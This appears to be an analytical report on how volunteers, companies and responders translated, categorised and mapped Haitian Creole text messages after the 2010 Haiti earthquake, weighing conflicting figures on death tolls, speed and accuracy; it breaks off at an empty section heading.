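# Lessons from the 2010 Haiti earthquake for using AI in humanitarian emergencies

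## What did the earthquake do to communication and relief in Haiti?

On 12 January 2010, at 16:53 local time, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti, the most powerful there in 200 years. Its epicentre was near the town of Léogâne, about 17 kilometres south-west of the capital, Port-au-Prince. Within days, volunteers, companies and aid agencies were building systems to translate, sort and map the information that people in the disaster area were sending out. Most of it was in Haitian Creole, the language of nearly all Haitians.

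Their work became one of the best-known cases in crisis informatics, the study of how people and organisations produce, share and use information in disasters, and the technology they use to do so. Aid agencies now use AI tools for many of the same tasks, often under similar time pressure. What people managed to do in 2010 depended heavily on which parts of Haiti's government and communications still worked after the earthquake.

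### The toll

The Haitian government, with help from the UN, the World Bank and other donors, spent five weeks in February and March 2010 assessing the damage. The resulting needs assessment, the Government of Haiti's *Haiti Earthquake PDNA* (2010), lists more than 220,000 dead and 300,000 injured. Some 1.3 million people were living in temporary shelters around the capital, and another half a million had left for other regions. The earthquake destroyed about 105,000 homes and damaged about twice as many. The cost came to US$7.8 billion, slightly more than Haiti's GDP in 2009.

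Nobody knows how many people died. The day after the earthquake, President René Préval guessed 30,000 to 50,000. The government's figure reached 230,000 within the year, and on the first anniversary Prime Minister Jean-Max Bellerive raised it to 316,000. He gave no explanation, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and some observers suspected that he wanted to keep reconstruction money flowing.

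Researchers who went door to door estimated much lower death tolls. In the Los Angeles Times' *Haiti* (2011), one team of North Americans and Haitians argued that about 158,000 people died in and around Port-au-Prince over six weeks. A draft report for USAID, the US government's aid agency, put the toll between 46,000 and 85,000. The US State Department held that draft back over what it called internal inconsistencies, according to KFF Health News' *USAID Report Questions Haitian Quake Death Toll*.

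*Mortality following the Haitian earthquake of 2010* (Doocy, Cherewick and Kirsch, 2013) reports the survey with the most fully described method. In January 2011, interviewers visited 1,197 affected households in the capital and asked who had lived there on the day of the earthquake and who had died of it. They found 24 deaths per 1,000 people, which implies about 74,000 deaths among the 3.1 million people in the affected areas. Adjusting for how badly homes were damaged lowers the estimate to about 64,000. With margins of error, the two estimates range from 49,000 to 87,000.

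This method misses families that died together, as the researchers acknowledge, because nobody is left to interview. A sample of street corners can also miss a block where an apartment building fell on everyone inside. Both errors lower the estimate. The team with the higher figure started from a sample of households drawn before the earthquake, which should reduce the first problem but not remove it. The official figure of 316,000 has no published method, and the burial figures and damage reports compiled in *Uncovering the 2010 Haiti earthquake death toll* (2013) also point to a number well below it. The plausible range is still very wide even though people have had years to check, and those deciding where to send rescue teams in the first week had far less information.

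The earthquake also wrecked the institutions that would normally have gathered such information. Three-quarters of Haiti's civil servants worked in the Port-au-Prince area. The presidential palace, parliament and the law courts collapsed, as did 28 of 29 ministry buildings, according to USAID's *Governance and Rule of Law*. It also reports that as much as 30% of the civil service died. USAID gives no basis for that figure, which may be too high, since even the official toll of 316,000 implies a death rate of about 10% across the affected areas. Still, the ministries clearly lost many staff.

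The UN's headquarters in Haiti, in the Christopher Hotel, also collapsed. UN News' *Secretary-General leads UN tribute to colleagues killed in Haitian quake* (2010) reports that Ban Ki-moon called this the greatest single loss in the organisation's history. The UN lost 102 people. UN News' *Haiti tests UN peacekeeping’s speed and flexibility, says top official* (2010) reports that 92 of them belonged to the peacekeeping mission, which lost its leadership.

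### What still worked, and what did not

The earthquake damaged the fixed telephone network most. Teleco, the long-standing operator, lost the building that housed its international switching centre and the landing station for the undersea cable. Mobile companies lost more than a hundred sites, including about fifty that belonged to Digicel, the largest company.

Most of the mobile network came back quickly. Mission 4636 was a collaboration that received free text messages sent to the number 4636 in Haiti and had people translate, categorise and locate them. Its organisers reported that 70 to 80% of towers were soon back in service, and that 83% of men and 67% of women had a mobile phone. The organisers were not network engineers, but their figures fit the government's assessment, which found that most operators had restored their services by March and that international calls had roughly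 doubled in the two months after the earthquake.

Even working cell towers would run for a few hours and then cut out for hours, as Nieman Lab described in *A year later, lessons for the media from the Haiti earthquake response* (2011). Text messages worked better than calls because a text could wait in a queue and be sent when the signal returned. Robert Munro, the Stanford linguist who ran Mission 4636's volunteer translation platform, recalled in *Crowdsourced translation for emergency response in Haiti* (2010) that people abroad could reach relatives fairly reliably within about a week. But on 25 January, one of his volunteers wrote in their chat room that only two calls had got through since the earthquake.

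Radio mattered more than any of this. On the day after the earthquake, three radio stations and one television station were still broadcasting. One of the three was probably Signal FM, which stayed on air throughout. Its owner, Mario Viau, and a large team of announcers told listeners around the clock where to find water and food and which hospitals were open, using notes people brought to the station, texts and, later, calls. Only about half of Haitian adults could read, so a website could not have done the same job. The Knight Foundation, an American funder of journalism, concluded in its review *Lessons from Haiti* that radio served the public's needs best, even though it had given grants to several of the new-media projects under review. Even the number 4636 reached most people by radio and word of mouth.

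The earthquake left 114, Haiti's emergency telephone service, essentially out of action, as Mission 4636's organisers found when they contacted it before opening their own number. Haiti had never had a complete equivalent of 911 in the United States, least of all for medical emergencies. With no Haitian dispatcher to receive requests for help, the organisers looked elsewhere and reached the US military through contacts in the US State Department.

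Most of the text messages were in Haitian Creole, which very few of the foreign responders, including the American troops, could read. The aid agencies had too few translators for their own needs. Someone trapped or hungry in Port-au-Prince might well have been able to send a text for help that the responders with helicopters could not understand.

### Who responded

Accounts of the response often divide it among foreign groups. Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Haiti earthquake* describes three communities: the US government, the UN and international agencies, and a new group of volunteers with information technology skills. This division shows fairly well who owned which website, but it gives the Haitian state no category of its own and counts Haitians abroad among the technology volunteers.

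Haitians were the first rescuers, digging through the rubble by flashlight on the first night. The government, by its own account, met foreign donors daily, and on 15 January it formed six working groups, led by ministers or senior officials, on areas such as health, food, water and shelter. Before the earthquake, Haitians living abroad were already sending home money worth more than a quarter of the country's economic output. After it, they supplied most of Mission 4636's volunteers, who worked from at least 49 countries. Staff at Radyo Pa Nou, a radio station in Brooklyn, took lists of names from families and traced people through acquaintances in the right neighbourhood.

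The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) organised the foreign agencies through the cluster system, which groups them by sector, such as health, water or shelter. OCHA also opened a shared website for their data.

The US military had the largest presence, with about 22,000 personnel, 33 ships and 130 aircraft at its peak, although USAID formally led the American effort. The military did much of its information work in Miami or on ships off the coast. The Coast Guard and the Marines, who became the main responders to messages sent to 4636, were therefore at some distance from the aid agencies' base at the Port-au-Prince airport. This helps explain why the two groups later gave such different accounts of the messages.

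Volunteer and technical communities, groups outside the formal aid system that offer mapping, software or data work in a crisis, also responded. Ushahidi Haiti, a public online crisis map run mainly by students at Tufts University near Boston, used Ushahidi's software, which began in 2008 as a way to record post-election violence in Kenya. Contributors to OpenStreetMap, a free map that anyone can edit, mapped the streets of Port-au-Prince. InSTEDD, a non-profit, provided messaging software and sent people to Haiti. Two Tufts graduate students, Jessica Heinzelman and Carol Waters, argued in the United States Institute of Peace's *Crowdsourcing Crisis Information in Disaster-Affected Haiti* that such groups filled a gap, because the formal system moved information among international teams and could not take in what came from Haitians. Both had worked on Ushahidi Haiti and had a stake in that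 argument, though the language barrier alone makes it believable.

Companies supplied much of the technology. Digicel carried the messages for free. Google helped develop Person Finder, a register of missing people, and Microsoft researchers built a Haitian Creole translation system in under five days. CrowdFlower provided a platform for microtasking, or splitting a large job into small tasks that many people do online. Its non-profit partner Samasource found paid workers in Haiti.

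In January 2010, crisis informatics was a young field with some promising software but almost no tested practice. Microtasking had been a business for a few years, and by 2008 researchers had shown that crowds could label English text about as accurately as experts. Munro knew of few controlled studies on processing large numbers of text messages in languages with few digital resources, and nobody had reported using a crowd to translate in real time, in an emergency or elsewhere. Earlier crisis-reporting projects had mostly collected information to understand what was happening, and had rarely used it to send someone to a particular address.

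### From the first night to the handover

Accounts of the first week differ by a few days, mostly about when the 4636 text-message service began. Connell (2010), in *In Haiti's Hour of Need, Texting "4636" Became a Lifeline*, wrote that it was ready overnight. VentureBeat reported that the organisers needed three days to secure the number, which had previously been used for weather reports, and Nieman Lab reported that the service was working four days after the earthquake. The later dates are easier to believe, since Connell also wrote that Josh Nesbit, the head of a text-messaging non-profit who brought the partners together, was still looking for a contact in Haiti on 13 January.

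| Date (2010) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 January | Samasource signs an agreement for a microtasking centre in the Haitian town of Mirebalais, 20 minutes before the earthquake. That evening David Kobia of Ushahidi puts a basic Haiti map online. |
| 13 January | Nesbit asks for help on Twitter, and a reply from Cameroon leads him to an engineer at Digicel. |
| 15 January | The Haitian government forms its six working groups. |
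| About 16 January | 4636 opens to free text messages. |
| 18–19 January | Ushahidi Haiti starts taking in translated 4636 messages, and US Marines start receiving the feed. |
| 27–28 January | Mission 4636 moves its volunteers to CrowdFlower's platform. The third week brings more messages than any other. |
| 18 February – 24 March | The government and donors carry out the needs assessment. |
| Late February – early April | Paid workers in Mirebalais gradually take over the translation from the volunteers. |

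People still disagree about whose idea 4636 was. Patrick Meier, a Tufts doctoral student on Ushahidi's core team, insisted on his blog, iRevolutions, that "the entire impetus for 4636 was the Haiti Crisis Map". Munro describes a message service that Nesbit's contacts put together, with the Tufts map running in parallel for the first couple of days and then joining it. Connell's report from February 2010 is closer to Munro's version. In it, Nesbit first wanted a messaging hub for users of his own organisation's software, and the link to the map came later. But Connell also gives Ushahidi most of the credit for the translation, which Munro's volunteers were doing on a different platform. The dispute matters because outsiders mostly did not measure the results, and many of the figures for speed, accuracy and lives saved come from one side or the other.

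In these weeks, volunteers, and later paid workers, translated text messages and added locations, and some of these reports went onto the public map. Engineers built machine translation for Haitian Creole from scratch. Aid agencies, soldiers and volunteers tried to share data on who needed what and who was already supplying it, often without knowing that someone else had just collected the same data.

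## How were text messages from Haiti translated, sorted and located?

Mission 4636's volunteers and workers translated, sorted and located messages almost entirely by hand, on a web page that showed them one message at a time. The organisers at first wanted only to collect and pass on news of missing people. They soon realised that people given a free number would text about whatever they most needed, so they opened a general reporting service instead.

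### One message, from phone to responder

Munro published a few sample messages without the senders' details. One reads "Fanm gen tranche pou fè yon pitit nan Delmas 31", meaning that a woman was in labour at Delmas 31, a street in the Delmas area of Port-au-Prince. *Scalable crisis relief* (Hester, Shaw and Biewald, 2010) quotes what looks like a longer version of the same text. Hester and Biewald worked for CrowdFlower. Together, these accounts and the organisers' description of the system show the path such a message took.

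People sent their texts to 4636, a brief number called a short code, which a phone company can open to everyone on its network. Connell reported that the code's owner was making little use of it and was happy to lend it. A text message does not record where the phone is, so unless the sender wrote down a place, nobody could send help without calling back.

The message then joined a queue on the web page. The organisers had adapted this page in about 48 hours from a missing-persons site that Tim Schwartz, a software developer in Los Angeles, had just built. Brian Herbert of Ushahidi added a ticketing system, which lets many people work through one queue. A volunteer who opened the page saw the message, a map, and boxes for a translation, a category and notes. For the first few weeks, the page also had boxes for the names of people mentioned and whether they were missing, found or dead.

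The volunteer first translated the text, in this case as "Undergoing children delivery Delmas 31", which is clumsy but clear enough to act on. Variations in Haitian Creole spelling made translation harder. Lewis listed some of them in *How to Build and Ship an MT Engine from Scratch*, his slides on Microsoft's translation system. People used accents inconsistently and shortened common words in several ways, so *mwen* ("I" or "my") could appear as *m*.

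Place names were even harder to interpret. *Mission 4636 and improving the Mechanical Turk* (2010), a blog post by a volunteer who had once lived near the southern town of Les Cayes, describes a message with the address "Ri 3, Fre Rigo Okay". The volunteer knew that Okay is the Creole name for Les Cayes, and so could match the address to the French label on the map, Rue 3, Frères Rigaud.

Volunteers then assigned each message a category. The organisers used a UN list with a few additions, such as requests to forward a message to someone. The main categories included emergencies (such as a woman in labour), threats, shortages of essentials such as food and water, missing people, and children on their own. Most had subcategories, so a volunteer could mark an emergency as a collapsed building or a contaminated water supply.

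To locate the message, the volunteer clicked on the map, and the page filled in the latitude and longitude. OpenStreetMap's contributors had raised the number of labelled roads and landmarks from dozens to thousands within days, but many places still had no label. Someone who knew the neighbourhood could click on the correct spot even where the map was blank. The longer version of the Delmas message made the location easier to find by naming a street corner and a church.

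Actionable reports also had to be flagged. The US military told the organisers which reports it had a mandate to answer: requests for water or other aid, urgent medical cases, supplies for hospitals and clinics, and children on their own. For the Ushahidi map, the test in *Ushahidi & The Unprecedented Role of SMS in Disaster Response* (Meier, 2010) was whether the location was good enough and the need specific enough for someone to respond. The Delmas message meets both conditions. About ten trusted people could also review finished messages, correct mistakes and contact responders directly about the most urgent. Some added notes after speaking to the sender.

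Finally, the report went out on a data feed, a stream of entries in a standard format that the responders' software could read. The organisers protected the feed with an access key because the messages contained names and phone numbers. In this case, Hester and colleagues quoted a reply in which the US Geological Survey said that the Coast Guard was acting on the message and that the coordinates were "100% accurate". The reply was sent before anyone could say how the birth had gone.

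The Coast Guard seems to have valued the translation more than the sorting or locating. Its staff tried to call senders back to confirm the details, so a rough location was often good enough. When the queue got so long that volunteers translated only the messages that looked important, the Coast Guard asked them to translate everything.

### Who did the work

About 2,000 speakers of Haitian Creole or French volunteered, more than half of them in the first week. Most were Haitians abroad. Social networks did not yet let users list the languages they spoke, so the organisers posted in Haitian Facebook groups and asked friends to ask their friends. One Facebook group was called "Together We Can Find 100,000 Speakers of Haitian Kreyol".

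They posted so quickly that Facebook's systems might have treated them as spammers. Munro reached the company's engineers through a Facebook executive who had once been in his research group at Stanford, and within five hours the engineers had exempted the project.

The organisers kept the address of the translation page off public websites so that people drawn by the news coverage would not come to read the messages. This probably lost them little help. When Samasource later publicly appealed for volunteers, none of those who joined stayed for more than a few hours. Everyone still doing a lot of work from the fourth week onwards had volunteered in the first week. The organisers attributed this to general exhaustion and the influence of friends, and there is no good way to separate the two.

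Volunteers could see how many messages were waiting. Meier and Munro (2010) report in *The Unprecedented Role of SMS in Disaster Response* that about a dozen people watched this number and called for help on Facebook as soon as it rose. When it fell close to zero, usually towards the end of the day, people could take a break. But some volunteers told CrowdFlower that a long queue made them feel hopeless, and Hester and colleagues suggested letting people hide the number.

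The page also had a chat room, which grew to around 40,000 lines. About 1,000 people used it, but around 100 of them wrote most of it. Munro and Fred Michel, a graphic designer in Montreal who processed more than 4,000 messages, together wrote a quarter. People asked about words and places. When one volunteer did not recognise "akwatab", another explained that it was a tablet for making water safe to drink. Another volunteer needed coordinates for Thomassin, in the hills beyond Pétion-Ville, where Google Maps had no street names, and a colleague who knew the area supplied them. Meier and Munro counted more than 200 exchanges of coordinates in the first two weeks.

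The volunteer who decoded the Les Cayes address thought the chat room made the system work better than ordinary microtasking, in which people usually work alone. That seems likely for place names, since nobody knows every district of a country. But Meier and Munro said they could not measure the benefit, because nobody had done the same work alone.

Volunteers spent days reading about other people's injuries and losses, and many were waiting for news of their own relatives. Munro chose some of the ten people with extra access after watching who took the lead in the chat room. He passed over some of the most dedicated volunteers because they had lost family in the earthquake and he did not want to make them responsible for catching every mistake. Years later, he was still unsure whether this was right.

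The work moved to CrowdFlower in the third week, mainly for security. Meier and Munro wrote that the organisers had worried from the start about possible security holes in their own page, though it had never lost a message. CrowdFlower had proper backups and more reliable servers, and could record who had handled each message. The company normally gives the same item to several workers and compares their answers, but here it mostly skipped that check to save time. One person's reading of a message therefore usually went straight to the responders.

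The move also led to paid work in Haiti. Samasource and a local organisation, FATEM, trained more than a hundred people in Mirebalais, and the US State Department paid for their work. Setting up took weeks because the organisers had to negotiate cargo space for computers on aid flights, and the first internet connection did not work. The workers began to take over in the sixth week, but their connection was still unreliable, so volunteers abroad covered the nights. Sharing the work this way was easy because both groups used the same web page.

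The workers' organisations received about 50 cents for each message, 30 cents for translating and categorising it and 20 cents for locating it. At that rate, all 80,000 messages that Mission 4636 handled would have cost $40,000. The organisers put the cost of paying for the whole job at $200,000 to $300,000, so their estimate must cover much more than payment per message.

By the organisers' count, workers in Mirebalais, Haiti, processed about a quarter of all reports. Hester and colleagues published a table of workers' locations in which Haiti accounts for less than 2% and the United States for 89%, but it leaves out 9,289 entries with no known location. Including them brings the total to 22,269, exactly the number of messages in their table of categories, so the location table almost certainly counts pieces of work, not people. With 42% of the locations missing, it can't disprove the organisers'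 figure.

### How much, and how fast

The people who ran and supplied the system gave different figures for its size and speed.

| Source and role | Volume | Time to process a message |
|---|---|---|
| Munro, who ran the volunteer platform, in 2010 | More than 40,000 messages in the first six weeks | Median under 10 minutes |
| Hester and colleagues, mostly CrowdFlower staff, in 2010 | About 100,000 messages through CrowdFlower; more than 5,000 in the busiest hour | Average of no more than 2 minutes |
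| Lewis, of Microsoft Research | Up to 5,000 messages an hour | None given |
| Mission 4636's organisers, in a later analysis | 80,000 messages, giving 45,000 relevant, unique reports; capacity of about 10,000 a day | Median under 5 minutes |

The figure of 5,000 messages an hour is hard to reconcile with the other figures. At that rate, volunteers would have reached their daily capacity in two hours and handled every message ever sent to 4636 in sixteen. After the first week, more than 1,000 messages a day were arriving. Hester and colleagues wrote that workers "filtered" 5,000 messages in the peak hour, and filtering included discarding blank, garbled or irrelevant texts, which takes seconds. Lewis gave the same number as the rate at which messages arrived from Haiti and needed translating. He thanked CrowdFlower in his credits, so the number may well have come from there and been misinterpreted.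 It is believable for a short burst of sorting, but not for translation.

CrowdFlower's total of 100,000 is also odd, because it is higher than the organisers' total for the whole project, even though the company joined at the end of January, when the service had been running for nearly two weeks. CrowdFlower probably counted everything that reached its servers, including repeats and junk. It collected only a little over 16,000 translations.

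CrowdFlower's workers classed few of the messages they sorted as emergencies. Of the 22,269 messages in the company's table, workers left the category blank for 44% and chose "other", which they also used when unsure, for 41%. They put only 691, or about 3%, under emergencies, and 13 were about a child alone. These figures start on 28 January, more than two weeks after the earthquake, so they miss the period when people were most likely to be trapped or badly hurt. Even so, a responder who relied on this feed in February would have found few urgent cases among many texts.

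The median of under five minutes is the best figure for speed, because the organisers calculated it afterwards from the times recorded for each message. A median is also less affected than an average by messages that nobody finished, some of which stayed in the system for a long time. The first platform kept only the time of the last change to each message, which makes the work look slower than it was. CrowdFlower's figure of two minutes covers only its own platform.

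These times run only until the report entered the feed. They do not include the time a text spent waiting for a signal in Haiti, or the time it took a responder to read the report and act on it.

### The separate route through Boston

The students who ran Ushahidi Haiti worked on laptops in a crowded dormitory living room, according to Lambert and Carlson (2010), who were both Tufts students. They started by collecting reports from radio, email, news and social media. In the second week they also began to take translated messages from Mission 4636, and to check and refine the locations.

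According to Meier, a volunteer read each translation and, if the location was unclear, texted the sender a ready-made reply in Haitian Creole asking for more information. When one message mentioned "Universite Wayal", the team wasn't sure that this meant the Royal University, so they asked the sender, who answered within minutes. Once the location was clear, the volunteer looked up the coordinates, wrote a title and description, and chose categories. After someone approved the report, it went onto the public map.

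The students did much of this in Google spreadsheets and copied the results into Ushahidi by hand. The software had never had to handle so many reports. Meier and Munro wrote that it could not cope with thousands of texts or hundreds of volunteers, so a group called Crisis Camp Boston built another system to sort the messages. Ushahidi's engineers changed the software almost every day for three weeks while it was in use.

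When Meier wrote his post, the students had mapped just over 1,500 text messages. They mapped about 3,000 before they stopped, less than 4% of the 80,000 messages and about 7% of the relevant ones.

Part of the reason is that the students were looking for the most urgent messages, and Ushahidi would not accept a report without coordinates, so anything they could not locate stayed off the map. They were also slow, taking a median of over four hours to locate a message that someone else had already translated. They did not speak Haitian Creole or know the country, so a nickname or a street missing from the map could require a long search. Then the new semester began. The students' output fell by about 80% between the second and third weeks, while that of the volunteers on the main platform fell by only 8%. The students later remembered the second week, not the third, as the busiest for 4636.

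Accounts differ on how much of the information reached responders through the team in Boston. Meier and Munro wrote in 2010 that the Marines were taking reports from the team within two days of 4636's launch. Mission 4636's organisers later said that every report had gone straight to the military through the protected feed, and that Boston had reprocessed only about 5% of them. On that account, the public map mostly duplicated reports the military had received directly. The students also published the text of the messages against the organisers' wishes, which raises questions of consent discussed in a later section.

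### Old technology and modest promises

The organisers chose tools that had been around for years because they thought it would have been irresponsible to try out new software on information that people's lives might depend on. Text messages and the chat software were older than the web. The forms used basic web technology from 1995, the feed used a format from 1999, and the newest major component, OpenStreetMap, dated from 2004.

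Munro had been researching how to sort text messages by machine and first considered doing this for 4636, but he decided it would not be accurate enough. He had also used microtasking in industry and at Stanford, and he saw thousands of Haitians abroad offering to help, so he proposed giving them the work as microtasks. Hester and colleagues later suggested that volunteers could have corrected machine translations.

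"Old technology" describes the system's parts better than the whole, because real-time translation by a crowd was new. The first version of the page took two days to build. The old parts do seem to have been reliable, though. Meier and Munro compared two connections that carried messages from the phone networks. The one run by local companies never failed. The other, run by an international NGO using its own untested software, had small outages almost daily and garbled accented letters. Munro had worked closely with the companies and was in dispute with the NGO's partners over the broadcasts described below, so he was not a neutral judge, but outages are fairly easy to check.

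The organisers never knew how many emergencies the responders could deal with and assumed it was very few, so they avoided promising help. Everyone who texted 4636 got the automatic reply "message received" in Haitian Creole, French and English. The organisers chose these words because they look alike in all three languages, so a person who read only one would not mistake the other two lines for extra information.

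Shortly after launch, the organisers turned down the chance to send a message about 4636 to every phone on Digicel's network. They could handle 10,000 messages a day, about one for every 1,000 people in Haiti. If 1% of the population had replied, ten days' work would have arrived at once, with the real emergencies mixed in. The organisers also feared that people would wait for rescuers who weren't coming instead of helping themselves or their neighbours.

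But they could not control how others described the number. While it was still running, Connell called it the rough equivalent of 911. Meier and Munro themselves called it an "emergency reporting and response system". Someone who heard about it on the radio could easily have expected it to send an ambulance.

The service nearly closed at the start of its second week because no one seemed to be acting on the messages. Two people from InSTEDD had taken the reports by hand to search and rescue teams at the airport for the first three days, but then left Haiti. The organisers tried to interest other aid agencies, with little success. A little over two days later, they heard that the US Coast Guard was still using the messages and wanted more of them.

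Whether to reply to individual senders was a harder decision. At first, volunteers could see senders' phone numbers and reply. The organisers soon hid the numbers because they were afraid that someone would write that help was coming when it was not. Three organisations offered to take over the replies, but all three offers fell through. After the move to CrowdFlower, the organisers could see who had read which messages, and they let volunteers reply again, but only to messages they had been given to translate. Meier and Munro counted at least fifty people who replied to senders, sending thousands of texts in all. The volunteers told people where to find the nearest aid station, how to get food coupons and where to charge a phone. A few also sent their own money, which the organisers kept quiet about at the time because they feared more people would text in the hope of cash.

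### When the broadcasts began

The only serious delays came from inside the partnership. The Thomson Reuters Foundation, the news company's charitable arm, had helped publicise 4636 on the radio. It also texted people in Haiti general advice on matters such as sanitation and clean water, and it began sending these texts from 4636 without telling the people who ran the translation.

People replied to the broadcasts, sending hundreds of texts within minutes of each one. According to Meier and Munro, the replies outnumbered genuine reports by at least ten to one. On the first day, messages waited for hours while the organisers looked for more translators, and it took them three days to work out what was causing the waves. During the worst waves, volunteers translated only messages that looked like emergencies, so for the first time the responders could not see everything and judge for themselves.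 Volunteers complained in the chat room that they had not seen an urgent message for a while. They also had less time to reply to individual people.

The broadcasts did not serve the recipients very well either. Anyone who texted 4636 was subscribed automatically and could not unsubscribe, and many people texted back to complain. For the first three weeks, the broadcasts reached only customers of Comcel, which had less than a fifth of mobile users. Digicel's customers, the large majority, received nothing even if they tried to subscribe. Meier and Munro thought this had made people distrust the number.

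The foundation seems to have meant well. When it learned of the problem, it asked its technical partners to stop replies from going to 4636. They did not, and several days later they extended the broadcasts to Digicel's network, again without warning. Meier and Munro estimated that the disruption came in bursts over about a week. The organisers later counted only one or two days when the backlog took hours to clear.

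This suggests they were right to refuse Digicel's offer. In early 2010, Meier put the broadcast list at about 7,500 phones. If a list of roughly that size could hold up emergency messages for hours, a text to every phone on the country's largest network would have delayed them much longer. Meier and Munro later proposed a code of conduct for text messaging in disasters, which would require separate numbers for outgoing information and incoming reports, and a way for people to unsubscribe.

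## How accurate were the crowdsourced reports?

Hester and colleagues concluded that they could not calculate how accurate the reports were, because usually only one person had read each message sent to 4636. They wrote that the system aimed to catch as many messages as it could, "perhaps at the expense of precision".

Several people later tested the reports' accuracy. Their scores for the categories alone range from 27% to 94%, but they can all be right because the testers measured different things on different messages.

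None of these tests covered the translations, which the Coast Guard valued most. Hester and colleagues printed one message in both languages, the text about the birth in Delmas, and the English is rough. In the Haitian Creole, a man gives his name, says his wife is about to give birth, and includes a house number and a church courtyard. The English leaves out his name, the number and the courtyard, and opens with "condition bloody about", which seems to match nothing he wrote. It kept the birth and the street, which was enough for the Coast Guard to act. One message can't show how good thousands of others were, but it does show that a translation could lose half of an address and still be useful.

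### Did volunteers choose the right category?

Munro, who had run the volunteer platform, noticed that some messages had reached several workers. Some people sent the same text repeatedly, and others sent identical texts from different phones. For a short time, CrowdFlower's software also handed out old messages when the queue was empty, which is one way the company checks its workers. Munro therefore had 9,170 repeated judgments on 1,971 messages.

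He used them to calculate inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different people give the same item the same label. He did not count it as a disagreement when one worker chose a broad category, such as emergency, and another chose a narrower one within it, such as collapsed building. He also left out two categories that workers had misused. Calculated this way, agreement on emergencies was 94.0%, the highest of any category.

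He left out the categories "other" and "response". The organisers had meant "response" for news of help that had already arrived, so its subcategory "food distribution" was for reports of where agencies were handing out food. Workers mostly applied that label to requests for food, which belonged under "food shortage". Munro blamed unclear instructions. CrowdFlower labelled the category "response request" in its own table, so the company seems to have misunderstood it too.

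The mistake affected many messages. In that table, "response" is the largest category after "other" and the blanks, with 1,435 messages, about twice the 734 in the category for shortages of essentials such as food and water. A relief worker who searched the feed for food shortages could easily have missed most of the people asking for food.

Removing "other" and "response" also removes most of the data, since they make up 86% of the labels that workers chose on CrowdFlower. The comparison then excludes any pair in which one worker called a message an emergency and another called it "other". The 94% therefore doesn't measure how many emergencies were labeled "other" or left unlabeled.

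The sample of messages was also unusual. If the 9,170 judgments had been spread evenly across the 1,971 messages, there would have been about 17,000 pairs of judgments to compare. Munro had more than 100,000, so most of the pairs must have come from a few texts that people sent over and over. Those texts may well have been easier or harder to label than the rest.

Some of the low scores are equally hard to interpret. Agreement on threats was only 55.6%, but there were fewer than ten repeated reports. Agreement on missing people was low partly because the rules changed. At first, any message containing a name counted as a missing person report, and some weeks later the organisers stopped collecting this information. For shortages, workers often disagreed over whether to label a message as food or water when the sender had asked for both.

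Workers' rate of agreement can be very different from their accuracy, as two invented examples show. Suppose ten people text that they have nothing to eat. Two workers label all ten messages "food distribution", which both misread as meaning that somebody should distribute food. Their agreement is 100%, but every label is wrong. Now suppose ten people ask for food and water, and one worker always picks the food label while the other always picks the water label. Their agreement is zero, although neither has made a mistake.

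Agreement is still worth measuring. Erle, Crowley and colleagues, including Munro, studied volunteers who graded photographs after Hurricane Sandy, and described agreement as a common measure when nobody knows the correct answer. It works best when people make their mistakes independently. Two workers who are each right 97% of the time, and who rarely make the same mistake, will agree on about 94% of messages, because 0.97 × 0.97 is about 0.94. If this had been true of Munro's workers, his figure would mean they were almost always right about emergencies. But the misuse of "response" shows that they could all make the same mistake, since they were all reading the same instructions.

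The public map did much worse in tests. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Volunteered Geographic Information for Emergency Response*, a master's thesis in geography, Camponovo (2013) relabelled the Ushahidi Haiti messages and compared his labels with the volunteers'. The map had eight main categories and 42 subcategories, and a volunteer could give one message several of them. The volunteers' main categories matched his for 49.88% of messages, and their subcategories matched for only 26.59%.

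Someone else might dispute his reading of the messages. He was one person working without the volunteers' time pressure, and the thesis uses the phrase "consistently categorized", which is more careful than "correct". Still, disagreement on half of the main categories is a lot, and reasonable differences over whether a message is mainly about water or health can hardly explain all of it.

Camponovo compared his result with an earlier estimate that 64% of the categories were correct. That estimate comes from *Independent Evaluation of the Ushahidi Haiti Project* (Morrow, Mock and colleagues, 2011), which the project commissioned and which covered 12 to 26 January 2010. The evaluators had planned to visit Haiti but ran short of time and money, so they could not ask the people who had sent the messages what they had needed. The gap between 64% and 50% could come simply from how strictly each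 reader treated messages with several labels. If a message asks for water and medicine and the volunteer ticked only water, one reader would count the label as correct and another would not.

The 94% and the 50% therefore measure different things. Munro compared workers with one another, and most of them were Haitians reading the original Haitian Creole. Camponovo compared students, who worked from translations, with himself. The two groups also used different lists of categories, and the students handled messages that they had picked out as urgent and could place on a map. Munro wanted to show that Haitians had processed the information at least as well as the foreigners who got the credit. He may be right, but these figures don't prove it. A proper test would give both groups the same messages and categories, and have people who know the language and the place decide which labels were right.

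The more pessimistic figures are the relevant ones for someone using the public map. They mean that counting the pins in a category, for example to compare the need for water in two districts, was unreliable. Reading the messages themselves, which appeared under the labels, was much more reliable.

### Did they put messages in the right place?

For locations, Munro had a better standard to check against. A humanitarian organisation had run a simulation to try out new software, in which people mapped about 1,000 of the 4636 messages again, with much better maps and less pressure than the volunteers of 2010. Munro acknowledged that the new locations were not perfect, but they were probably better than the originals. He used them to check the work of both the volunteers on the main platform, most of whom spoke Haitian Creole, and the students in Boston.

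The two groups were about equally accurate. The students had a slightly lower average distance from the reference location, while the Haitian Creole speakers had a slightly lower median distance, and only the difference in medians was statistically significant. The speakers' average was probably raised by a few messages that they placed far from the correct location. Munro found a few such errors that the students had corrected.

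| | Mostly Haitian Creole speakers | Students in Boston |
|---|---|---|
| What they started from | The original text | An English translation |
| Typical (median) error | Slightly smaller | Slightly larger |
| Average error | Slightly larger | Slightly smaller |
| Median time | Under 5 minutes, including translation | Over 4 hours |

Accuracy improved significantly when the students refined a location that a Haitian Creole speaker had already chosen. The students and the Creole speakers also each found some places that the other group could not. A second check was therefore worthwhile, even from people who had never been to Haiti, as long as it didn't delay sending out the first location.

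The difference in speed is very large, but it is not a fair measure of how hard each group worked. Munro measured the time from a message's arrival to its processing, including any time before someone opened it. The students also chose which messages to work on. Even so, coordinates that took four hours would usually be useless for a message about a woman in labour, however accurate they were.

The wording of the messages limited how accurately anyone could locate them. *Characterising Locality Descriptions in Crowdsourced Crisis Information* classifies the Haiti reports using a scheme that biologists had developed for records of where people found mammals. It finds mainly problems with vagueness, ambiguity and precision. A text that says only "Delmas 73" could come from anywhere along a street, but the map needs a single point. Researchers at the European Commission found 17 different messages,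 in several categories, mapped to exactly that point. Someone looking at the map could mistake these for 17 problems at one building.

### Could text messages show where the damage was?

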